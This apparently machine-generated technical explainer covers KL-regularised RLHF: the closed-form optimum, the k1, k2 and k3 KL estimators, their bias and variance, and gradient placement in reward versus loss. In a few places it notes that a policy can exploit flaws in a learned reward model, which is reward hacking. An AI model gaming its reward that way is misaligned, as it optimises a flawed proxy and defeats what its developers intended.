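# Variance and bias of sampled estimators for KL-regularised preference optimisation

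## The KL-regularised objective and what has to be sampled

KL-regularised preference optimisation trains a language model to give responses that people prefer, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

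The language model in this last stage is called the *policy*, written π. It has to stay close to the *reference policy*, π_ref, which is typically a frozen copy of the policy from before the stage began. π(y) is the probability that the policy answers a given prompt with the response y. The notation usually omits the prompt because each formula holds for one prompt at a time.

### The objective and its optimum

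The policy should maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses sampled from the policy. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the *log-ratio* log π(y) − log π_ref(y). It is zero when the two models agree on every response, and it grows when the policy puts probability where the reference policy has little. The divergence is not symmetric. KL(π‖π_ref) is the *reverse KL*; the *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's responses instead. The number β sets how much reward one unit of divergence costs.

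The penalty exists partly because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, trained on a limited set of responses and less reliable on responses unlike those. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave this as one reason for using the penalty with the language model GPT-2. They also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where labellers judged only the style of a continuation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also described the penalty as an entropy bonus, meaning that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, warn that training can also erase skills the model already had.

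Most RLHF implementations include the KL penalty, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; November 2026 version). However, many developers switch it off when they train reasoning models on verifiable rewards, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as recent work without it. An answer checker probably leaves a policy less to exploit than a learned reward model does, so the case for the penalty is strongest where the reward comes from preferences. Even there, the penalty has drawbacks. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the penalty's own bias-variance trade-offs among the difficulties of RLHF, and adds that tuning the penalty can materially change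 the final model's behaviour.

The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by −β turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] = E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), produces such a distribution; call it π*. The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions agree, the best policy is π* itself:

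π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) both give this result. The optimal policy π* reweights the reference policy so that each extra β of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by e (about 2.72). A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The derivation also shows that the objective for a policy π is exactly β KL(π‖π*) below its maximum. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses that divergence as an evaluation measure in problems small enough to compute π*.

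The later arguments are easy to check by hand on a small example. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, with π = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5). In natural logarithms, the log-ratio is log 1.6 = 0.470 for A and log 0.4 = −0.916 for B. The reverse KL is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193, and the forward KL is 0.223. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, π is optimal when β is about 0.72. When β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A a probability above 0.9999, so the penalty has little effect on it.

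### Why exact sums are impossible

Adding up the terms is easy with two responses but impossible in practice with real text. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and had the policy write continuations of 24 tokens. That allows 50,257^24, or about 10^113, continuations, and doubling the length squares the count. A program can sum over the 50,257 candidates for one next token, but not over whole responses. The constant Z has the same problem, so the formula for π* does not by itself provide a usable model.

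Training code therefore draws a modest number of responses and averages over them. Four quantities come from samples of one kind or another:

- The value of the KL divergence. Developers monitor it, and some steer by it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they raised or lowered β by up to 2% per step according to the gap between the measured KL and a target. An error in the measurement then becomes an error in β. Three per-sample formulas, k1, k2 and k3, are in common use.
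- The gradient of the KL divergence, meaning the change in the divergence for a small change in each of the policy's parameters. Training acts on this quantity, and a good estimate of the value does not guarantee a good estimate of the gradient.
- The gradient of the expected reward.
- The preference signal itself. The reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons by people who often disagree. In the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a subset of comparisons.

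### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An *estimator* is a rule that turns samples into a guess at some target. Its *bias* is the gap between its average and the target, where the average runs over all the samples it might have received. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between the estimator and its own average. The *mean squared error*, which is the average squared distance from the target, combines them:

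mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n but does not change the bias. A biased estimator with low variance can therefore be better than a noisier unbiased one when the batch is small, but worse when it is large. Over thousands of training updates, noise partly cancels, while a consistent bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

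### The score-function gradient

The gradient of the expected reward looks at first like another impossible sum, because it contains the derivative of every response's probability. The identity ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y) removes the difficulty:

∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

The last expression is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it without bias. For each sampled response, the estimate is the reward multiplied by ∇log π(y), the *score function*, where log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The reward needs no derivative, provided that r(y) does not depend on the policy's parameters. The log-ratio inside the KL term does depend on them, and much of the later disagreement about implementation stems from this dependence.

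The score function has an average of zero over the policy's own samples, because probabilities always sum to one:

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

In the two-response case, let a single parameter θ set the probability of A through π(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The score is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and its mean is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.16. A single sample gives an estimate of either 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 or 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. The estimate has mean 0.16 and variance 0.774, and on average one sample in five gives the wrong sign.

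Most of that noise comes from the level of the rewards, which carries no information about which response is better. Subtracting a *baseline* b from the reward takes it out. As long as b does not depend on the sampled response, the zero-mean identity leaves the average untouched:

E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] − b × 0.

With b equal to the average reward of 2.8, the two possible estimates become 0.04 and 0.64. Their expected value is still 0.16, and the variance falls to 0.058. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient would take 3,025 samples without the baseline and 225 with it. The average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one. In this example, b = 2.2 would remove the variance entirely. If the rewards had been 1 and 0, subtracting their average of 0.8 would have increased the variance.

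Since nobody knows the average reward exactly, the baseline also has to come from samples. The *leave-one-out baseline* requires K responses to the same prompt and gives each response the average reward of the others:

b_k = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{i≠k} r(y_i).

Lambert explains that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. If the baseline is instead the average of all K rewards, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of (K − 1)/K. With four responses, the estimate in the example averages 0.12 instead of 0.16, a bias of −0.04 that sampling more groups does not remove. For the reward alone, this is equivalent to a slightly smaller step size. The bias matters more when the KL gradient comes from a separate term that does not shrink, because the penalty's weight relative to the reward is then a third larger than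 β.

### Older samples and stopped gradients

These averages all assume *on-policy* sampling, where responses come from the current policy. Much training is at least slightly *off-policy*. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, and the policy changes after the first step. Large systems may also generate responses on one set of machines and train on another, and the copies of the model on each can briefly differ.

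An *importance weight* corrects for the difference. For samples from an older policy μ,

E_π[f(y)] = E_μ[f(y) π(y)/μ(y)].

Suppose the responses in the example came from μ = (0.5, 0.5). The weights are then 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The unweighted average reward would be 2.5, while the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.8, the correct expected reward under the current policy. Weighting can greatly increase the variance, because the weight of a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each of a hundred tokens is 5% more likely under the current policy than under μ, the response has a weight of about 131.

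Developers usually write a loss and let software compute its gradient. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating. For example, minimising −stop-gradient(r(y) − b) × log π(y) reproduces the score-function estimate with a baseline.

The two usual placements of the KL penalty differ in whether the code differentiates through the KL estimate. With *KL in reward*, the code applies a stop-gradient to the estimate, multiplies it by β and subtracts it from the reward, so the estimate affects training only as a multiplier of the score function. With *KL as loss*, the estimate is a separate loss term, and the code differentiates through it. The two placements can therefore update the policy differently even when they use the same formula and report the same divergence.

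The two best-known training algorithms differ on this point. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps per batch with token-level importance weights. It clips those weights so that changing a token's probability beyond a set proportion does not improve the objective further. Its baseline comes from a second network, the value function, which predicts the remaining reward at each token. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts a KL estimate from the reward at every token (KL in reward).

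Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipped weights but replaces the value function with a group of responses to the same prompt, often about eight. Every token in a response receives the same signal, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward, so dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward gradient but not the KL gradient. The effective strength of the penalty therefore varies from prompt to prompt even when β is fixed.

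## Estimating the size of the KL divergence from samples

Sometimes a developer only needs to measure KL(π‖π_ref), either for a training log or to adjust β. The measurement uses responses sampled from the policy, with each response's log-probability under both models. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post, describes three formulas that each estimate the KL from one such response. All three use the ratio r = π_ref(y)/π(y), so the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is −log r.

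### Three formulas

The simplest estimate, **k1 = −log r**, is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased because the KL divergence is defined as the average log-ratio. A single value can be negative, though the divergence never is, and when the two models are close, the positive and negative values almost cancel. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL between two nearby distributions is about half the variance of the log-ratio. The standard deviation of k1 is therefore about √(2 KL), which shrinks more slowly than the KL does. At a divergence of 0.005, it is about 0.1, or 20 times the divergence. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 samples.

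The second estimate, **k2 = ½(log r)²**, relies on the fact that r has an average of one over the policy's samples:

E[r] = Σ π(y) π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) = 1.

Let s be the log-ratio, so that r = exp(−s) = 1 − s + s²/2 − …. Since r has mean 1, averaging both sides and dropping the higher terms gives E[s] ≈ E[s²]/2. The left side is the KL and the right side is the mean of k2. Every sample of k2 is at least zero, so the estimate doesn't rely on positive and negative values cancelling. Dropping the higher terms introduces a bias, however. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that the exact mean of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL, which can be above or below the true KL.

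To get the third estimate, Schulman added a *control variate* to k1. A control variate is a quantity whose average is already known and whose fluctuations tend to offset those of the estimator. Here it is r − 1, which has a mean of zero. When the policy gives a response less probability than the reference policy does, k1 is negative and r − 1 is positive, so the two partly offset each other. For any fixed number λ,

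−log r + λ(r − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the KL. The λ with the lowest variance depends on averages that are as hard to compute as the KL itself, so Schulman set λ = 1. The result, **k3 = r − 1 − log r**, is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

In the running example, with π = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5), r is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. The true KL is 0.193.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Mean | Standard deviation |
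|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

With λ = 0.739, both responses would give 0.193, so the variance would be zero. Setting λ to one overshoots but still removes almost two-thirds of k1's standard deviation.

Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, using ten million samples. The means were 0.1 apart in the first test and 1 apart in the second, which gives true KL divergences of 0.005 and 0.5. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

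| Estimate | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

In the second test, k3 had a lower spread than k2 and no bias, and Schulman wrote that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". k3 also had a lower spread than k1 in both tests. Shah and colleagues write that practitioners often prefer k3 to k1 because of its lower variance.

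### Why the best formula depends on the number of samples

In the running example, k2 has a bias of −0.020. Averaging more responses does not reduce this bias, so the mean squared error of k2 can never fall below 0.0004. The bias hardly matters with one sample, where the mean squared error is 0.016 for k2, 0.038 for k3 and 0.307 for k1. k3 becomes more accurate than k2 at 55 samples, and k1 becomes more accurate than k2 at 701.

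Tang and Munos found the same pattern with 100 possible responses instead of two. They drew random scores for the reference policy, added further noise to get the policy, and averaged the squared error over 100 repetitions. With few samples, k2 and k3 had a lower error than k1. As the number of samples grew, the error of k2 levelled off while the errors of k1 and k3 kept falling, and k3 had a lower error than k1 overall.

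A KL value in a training log is usually an average over a whole batch, which may contain hundreds of responses or more. Unless the policy is still very close to the reference policy, the bias of k2 is a real problem at that batch size, and the choice is between k1 and k3.

### When k3 is worse than k1

The control variate adds noise of its own. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, showed that the covariance between k1 and r − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. It follows that

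Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2[KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

The *chi-square divergence* χ²(π_ref‖π) is the variance of r. k3 therefore has a lower variance than k1 only when the chi-square divergence is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. In the running example, the chi-square divergence is 0.56 and twice the sum is 0.83, so k3 has the lower variance.

For Schulman's normal distributions, k3 has a lower standard deviation than k1 only up to a KL of about 0.63. The larger of the two KLs he tested, 0.5, is just inside this range. If the means are 2 apart, the KL is 2. The standard deviation of k1 is then also 2, and that of k3 is 3.5 times as large. The random distributions of Tang and Munos should also have a KL of roughly 0.5, so their test does not cover the range where k3 is worse than k1 either.

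The k3 estimator has high variance when the policy rarely produces a response that the reference policy often does. Suppose that training has moved the policy in the running example to (0.99, 0.01), so the KL is now 0.637. The value of k3 is 0.188 for response A and 45.1 for response B. Its expected value is still correct, but it depends on a response that appears, on average, once in a hundred samples. More than a third of all batches of 100 contain no B, and in these batches the k3 estimate is 0.188, while the k1 estimate is 0.683, which is much closer to the true KL. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 4.5 for k3 and 0.46 for k1.

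With continuous distributions, the variance of k3 can be infinite. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that, for two normal distributions, it is finite only if the sampling distribution has more than half the variance of the reference distribution. To violate this condition, they sampled from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and used a reference distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which gave a true KL of 1.134. In each of four runs of 10,000 samples, the average of k1 was within 0.01 of the true value. The averages of k3 ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and its measured standard deviation ranged from 1.5 to 26.7. All four k3 averages were too low for the same reason as in the batches without B.

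Liu and colleagues also show that k3 is biased if the reference policy can produce responses that the policy never produces, because r then no longer averages one. In their example the true KL is log 2, or 0.693, but k3 averages 0.193. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so this bias should matter mainly when the sampling code discards unlikely tokens. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies.

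A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length has finitely many responses, so the variance of k3 is finite as long as the policy gives each of them some probability. The variance can still be very large, because the chi-square divergence compounds with length. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) breaks this divergence down into one term per token, each multiplied by the squared probability ratio of everything before that token, whereas the KL adds up across tokens. For a response made of ten independent choices, each like the one in the running example, the KL is 1.93 and k1 has a standard deviation of 1.75. If k3 uses the probability ratio of the whole response, its standard deviation is 9.0.

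If the code instead computes k3 for each token and adds up the ten values, the sum is still an unbiased estimate of the whole response's KL, but its standard deviation is only 0.62. The choice makes no difference for k1, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response. The PyTorch function computes k3 token by token, so long responses are not a good argument against it, though a single token can still cause problems if the policy gives it almost no probability and the reference policy does not.

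Amini and colleagues tested the whole-response version on real text. Their reference policy was a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews, and they trained a copy of it to write positive ones. They took 512 review openings of two to eight tokens and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The average KL was 6.76, far above the values in the earlier tests. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. k3 also averaged only 6.28. Amini and colleagues attribute this shortfall to numerical instability in computing r, but missing rare responses could also cause it. k3 varied most for neutral and negative openings, where the trained model occasionally wrote a negative review to which the reference policy assigned a high probability. Fitting λ to 1,000 samples brought the standard deviation back to 0.16, no better than k1 alone.

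Rounding errors become a problem when the divergence is very small. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that two separately computed log-probabilities can round to the same number, so that their difference is lost. k3 also loses precision when r is close to one, because r − 1 and −log r nearly cancel. In one of Amos's examples with 32-bit numbers, the log-ratio is 10⁻⁸ and k3 evaluates to exactly zero. The remedy is to subtract the models' raw scores before normalising them, and to compute k3 from its power series when the log-ratio is near zero. Amos did not measure the effect on training. It is probably small with 32-bit numbers, because the lost quantities are tiny, but 16-bit formats lose much larger differences.

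### Averaging exactly over the next token

k1 uses only the token that the policy happened to sample at each position. Yet both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at that point, and Amini and colleagues use all of them. For each *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the response so far, their estimator computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions:

Σ_v π(v | prefix) log[π(v | prefix)/π_ref(v | prefix)],

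where v runs over the vocabulary. It then adds up these values along the sampled response. The sum is unbiased because the KL of whole responses equals the expected sum of the next-token KLs, with the expectation over prefixes that the policy produces. It is also never negative.

The method is an example of *Rao-Blackwellisation*, which replaces a random quantity X by its average given some other information T. The variance of X has two parts:

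Var(X) = Var(E[X | T]) + E[Var(X | T)].

Here X is the log-ratio of one token and T is the prefix before it. The replacement keeps the first part of the variance and removes the second, so for a single token, the variance of the new estimator cannot exceed that of k1.

Amini and colleagues also stated this guarantee for the whole response, but it fails in that case. Each token's average is conditioned on a different prefix, so the sum is not the average of the total log-ratio given any single T. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a counterexample with two equally likely responses, each twice as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. k1 always equals log 2 (about 0.693), so it has no variance, while the Rao-Blackwellised estimate is either 0.144 or 1.242, depending on which response is sampled.

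These numbers arise, for example, if the policy chooses a or b as its first token with equal probability, while the reference policy gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. After a, the policy always continues with a token to which the reference policy gives a probability of 1/3, while after b the models agree. Choosing a gives a low log-ratio on the first token and a high one on the second, and these offset each other in k1. Rao-Blackwellisation averages out the difference between a and b on the first token but keeps the difference in what follows. More generally, the Rao-Blackwellised estimator does worse than k1 only when sampled tokens with unusually low log-ratios tend to lead to prefixes where the models disagree more, and this tendency is strong enough to outweigh the noise that the averaging removes.

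That does not seem to happen in the film-review task. Rao-Blackwellisation reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. The one-sample reduction roughly halves the variance, about the same effect as doubling the number of responses. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* reproduces the reduction and improves on it. The Rao-Blackwellised estimate equals k1 plus a zero-mean correction, so the correction can have an adjustable coefficient, like λ in k3. Fitting that coefficient lowered the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90. The original figures are much smaller, probably because Amini and colleagues measured the spread of an average over all 512 prompts.

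The additional sum takes little computation compared with generating a token, which already requires computing a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Memory is the bigger obstacle. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32-bit numbers, the next-token distributions for a response of 1,000 tokens take up about 200 megabytes per model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes an approximation that uses less memory by drawing a few extra tokens at each prefix and storing only those tokens and their log-probabilities. The extra tokens are used only to estimate the next-token KL, so the model does not have to continue the response from them. Others, such as Wang, Jin and colleagues in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (2026), sum over the most likely tokens.

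### Clipping the log-ratio

A cruder way to reduce variance is to clip the log-ratio, replacing values above a threshold τ with τ and values below −τ with −τ. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves A at 0.470 and moves B from −0.916 to −0.5. The standard deviation of k1 falls from 0.55 to 0.39, but its mean rises from 0.193 to 0.276. Clipping therefore gives a lower mean squared error with up to 22 samples and a higher one with more.

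Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the bias from clipping is at most the average amount removed, E[max(|s| − τ, 0)]. Taking more samples does not reduce this bias. Clipping large negative log-ratios makes the KL estimate too big, as in the example, while clipping large positive ones makes it too small. Underestimation is more dangerous for monitoring, because a clipped average can never exceed τ. With a threshold of 5 on whole-response log-ratios, the KL of 6.76 in the film-review task would be estimated at less than 5 however many responses the developer sampled.

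A larger batch has less noise to suppress, so the threshold should rise with the amount of data. Tang, Chen and He derive a rule for what share of the log-ratios to clip, given the number of prompts and responses per prompt. At 95% confidence with eight responses per prompt, the rule clips about 13% for 1,000 prompts and 4% for 10,000. It minimises a worst-case bound on the error rather than the error itself, so it probably clips more than necessary.

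## The case for an unbiased gradient of the whole-response KL

Differentiating an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can produce the gradient of a different quantity, or a gradient that averages to zero. Tang and Munos, Liu and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues therefore argue that developers should judge a KL penalty by its gradient. If the stated objective is E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), the average update should be the gradient of that objective.

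An unbiased gradient optimises the objective the developer stated. That objective has a known optimum, and β is the weight on each unit of divergence. An update that follows some other quantity leads to a different optimum, and β then weights that quantity instead. Tang and Munos argue that developers who want a KL penalty should get the one they wrote down, though they do not claim that such a penalty is worth having. They call the k3 loss used in GRPO a bug rather than a design choice.

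### The two parts of the gradient

Let k(y) be any per-sample estimate of the KL, such as k1, k2 or k3. Its average depends on the policy's parameters in two ways. The formula for k(y) contains π(y), and the parameters also determine how often the policy produces each response. The product rule separates the two:

∇E[k(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇k(y) + Σ k(y) ∇π(y) = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)].

The term E[∇k(y)] is the *estimate part*, which the papers call the path-wise derivative. The term E[k(y) ∇log π(y)] is the *sampling part*, which has the same form as the score-function gradient of a reward.

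Automatic differentiation computes only the estimate part. When the code evaluates the loss, the sampled responses are fixed lists of tokens. The software can trace how k(y) changes with the parameters, but it has no record that the responses also depended on them. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026), which develops losses for tuning language models, gives the same explanation.

KL as loss therefore gives only the estimate part of the gradient, while KL in reward, with its stop-gradient, gives only the sampling part. Shah and colleagues point out that neither part is the correct gradient in general. Whether one of them is enough depends on the formula for k.

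### Each estimate in each placement

**k1.** The reference policy is fixed, so the derivative of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) is just ∇log π(y), the score function. Its average is zero. The estimate part of k1 thus vanishes, and the sampling part is the entire gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)].

k1 in reward gives this gradient without bias. k1 as loss gives no penalty at all, and π_ref does not even appear in its gradient. Combined with a reward and a baseline b, the sampled update is (r(y) − b − β) ∇log π(y), so the only effect of the penalty is to raise the baseline by β. That can make the reward gradient noisier. In the running example, with rewards of 3 and 2, b = 2.8 and β = 0.1, the variance rises from 0.058 to 0.078.

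Differentiating k2, which is half the squared log-ratio, gives the log-ratio times ∇log π(y). Using k1 in the reward gives the same expression, so k2 as a loss and k1 in the reward agree on every sample, not just on average. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for on-policy samples and recommend either as the default. The equivalence covers only the penalty, so code that later normalises the reward, or clips one term but not the other, can still make the two updates differ.

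k2 is a biased estimate of the KL's value, but automatic differentiation of k2 gives an unbiased estimate of the KL's gradient. The full gradient of k2's average has two parts, one from how the policy's parameters affect which responses are sampled and one from how they affect k2 on a given response. Automatic differentiation leaves out the first part, and the average of the second equals the KL gradient. Including both parts would give the wrong gradient, because k2's average is not the KL.

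**k3.** The derivative of r − 1 − log r is (1 − r) ∇log π(y), where r = π_ref(y)/π(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average. The rest is

−E[r ∇log π(y)] = −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

k3 as loss therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, reached the same result independently. (Both they and Tang and Munos call this direction the "reverse" KL.)

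The whole effect comes from the control variate r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Tang and Munos show that if the control variate has a coefficient λ, the loss gives λ times the forward-KL gradient. A developer who tuned λ to get a steadier KL estimate would also change the strength of the penalty, and setting λ = 0 would remove the penalty entirely.

k3 in reward supplies the sampling part. The two parts must add up to the reverse-KL gradient, since k3 is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL. Its average gradient is therefore

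∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The running example shows how much these differences matter. The policy is (0.8, 0.2), the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5), and the parameter θ is the logit of response A, so the score is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The true gradient is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222.

Training subtracts β times this gradient, which lowers θ and moves the policy back towards (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the average gradient from each placement and from using the same estimate in both.

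| Estimate | As loss | In reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| k2 | 0.222 | −0.049 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.078 | 0.222 |

k3 in reward has the wrong sign, so this penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. k3 is large for responses that the policy has made rarer (0.584 for B, against 0.095 for A). Used as a deduction from the reward, it punishes B for having become rare, which makes B rarer still and increases the next deduction. The sign is not always wrong. With a reference policy of (0.9, 0.1) and the same policy, the gradient from k3 in reward is −0.030. That points back towards the reference, although the true gradient of −0.130 is more than four times as strong.

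Shah and colleagues note that putting an unbiased KL estimate, such as k3, in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient on-policy. A single loss can do the same if the code multiplies k(y) by π(y)/stop-gradient(π(y)). This ratio always equals one, but its derivative is ∇log π(y), so differentiating the product gives both ∇k(y) and k(y)∇log π(y). Vojnovic and Yun propose this correction for GRPO with the sampling policy in the denominator, so that the ratio also serves as an importance weight for older samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the corrected k3 among the estimates that are unbiased in both value and gradient.

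Shah and colleagues checked the k1 and k3 results on a two-parameter model of binary sequences, for which the true gradient can be computed. Each token's probability depended on how many ones came before it. They repeated the estimate 200 times, with 1,000 sequences each time. k1 in reward had little bias, while k3 in reward had the most. k1 as loss had fairly low variance, but this is no advantage because its expected gradient is zero.

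### How the penalties behave far from the reference

k2 as loss and k3 as loss both multiply the score function by a coefficient. It is −log r for k2 (and for k1 in reward) and 1 − r for k3. A positive coefficient makes the sampled response less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. The two always have the same sign, and they nearly coincide when r is close to one:

−log r = (1 − r) + ½(1 − r)² + ….

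Further away they separate, and not symmetrically.

| π(y)/π_ref(y) | −log r (k1 in reward, k2 as loss) | 1 − r (k3 as loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1/1.1 | −0.095 | −0.10 |
| 1/10 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 1/100 | −4.61 | −99 |

When the policy has made a response much more likely than the reference does, the k3 coefficient levels off just below one. Liu and colleagues regard this as a weakness because it occurs late in training, when the policy has concentrated on high-reward responses. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.001 and training has raised it to 0.5. The true gradient for A's logit is 1.73, but k3 as loss gives only 0.50. If A scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the penalty is weak in the case where the developer most needs it to be strong.

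In the opposite tail, updates are rare but very large. With a policy of (0.99, 0.01) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), B has a coefficient of −49 under k3 and −3.9 under k2. When k3 is used as a loss, the average gradient is 0.49, more than ten times the true value of 0.045. Nearly all of it comes from B, so a batch without B gives a gradient of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single-sample gradient is 4.8 for k3 and 0.38 for k2. The variance of the coefficient 1 − r is again the chi-square divergence, as Liu and colleagues note. Developers chose k3 for its low variance, but its gradient does not have low variance. Even with a milder policy of (0.8, 0.2), the standard deviation of the gradient is 0.45 for k3 and 0.26 for k2.

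For developers who mainly want stability, Liu and colleagues also describe the coefficient π(y) − π_ref(y), which is used in the MiniMax-01 model and always lies between −1 and 1. However, it comes from minimising squared differences in probability, so it also departs from the stated objective.

### A different optimum when there is a reward

The direction of the KL matters when there is a reward, because the policy settles where the reward balances the penalty, and that point depends on the direction. Without a reward, the direction hardly affects the final policy, because both divergences reach their minimum when the policy equals the reference.

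For the forward KL, the policy maximises Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), apart from a constant, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response equal to a common multiplier λ gives r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, and hence

π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived this form while analysing the search procedure of the game-playing program AlphaZero. Tang and Munos apply it to k3 as loss. Multiplying the condition by π(y) and summing over responses shows that λ is β plus the policy's average reward, r̄. The optimum can therefore also be written as

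π(y) = π_ref(y)/(1 − (r(y) − r̄)/β),

which is the form that Vojnovic and Yun obtain for GRPO, with GRPO's normalised reward in place of r. Under the reverse KL, by contrast, the factor multiplying π_ref(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)/β).

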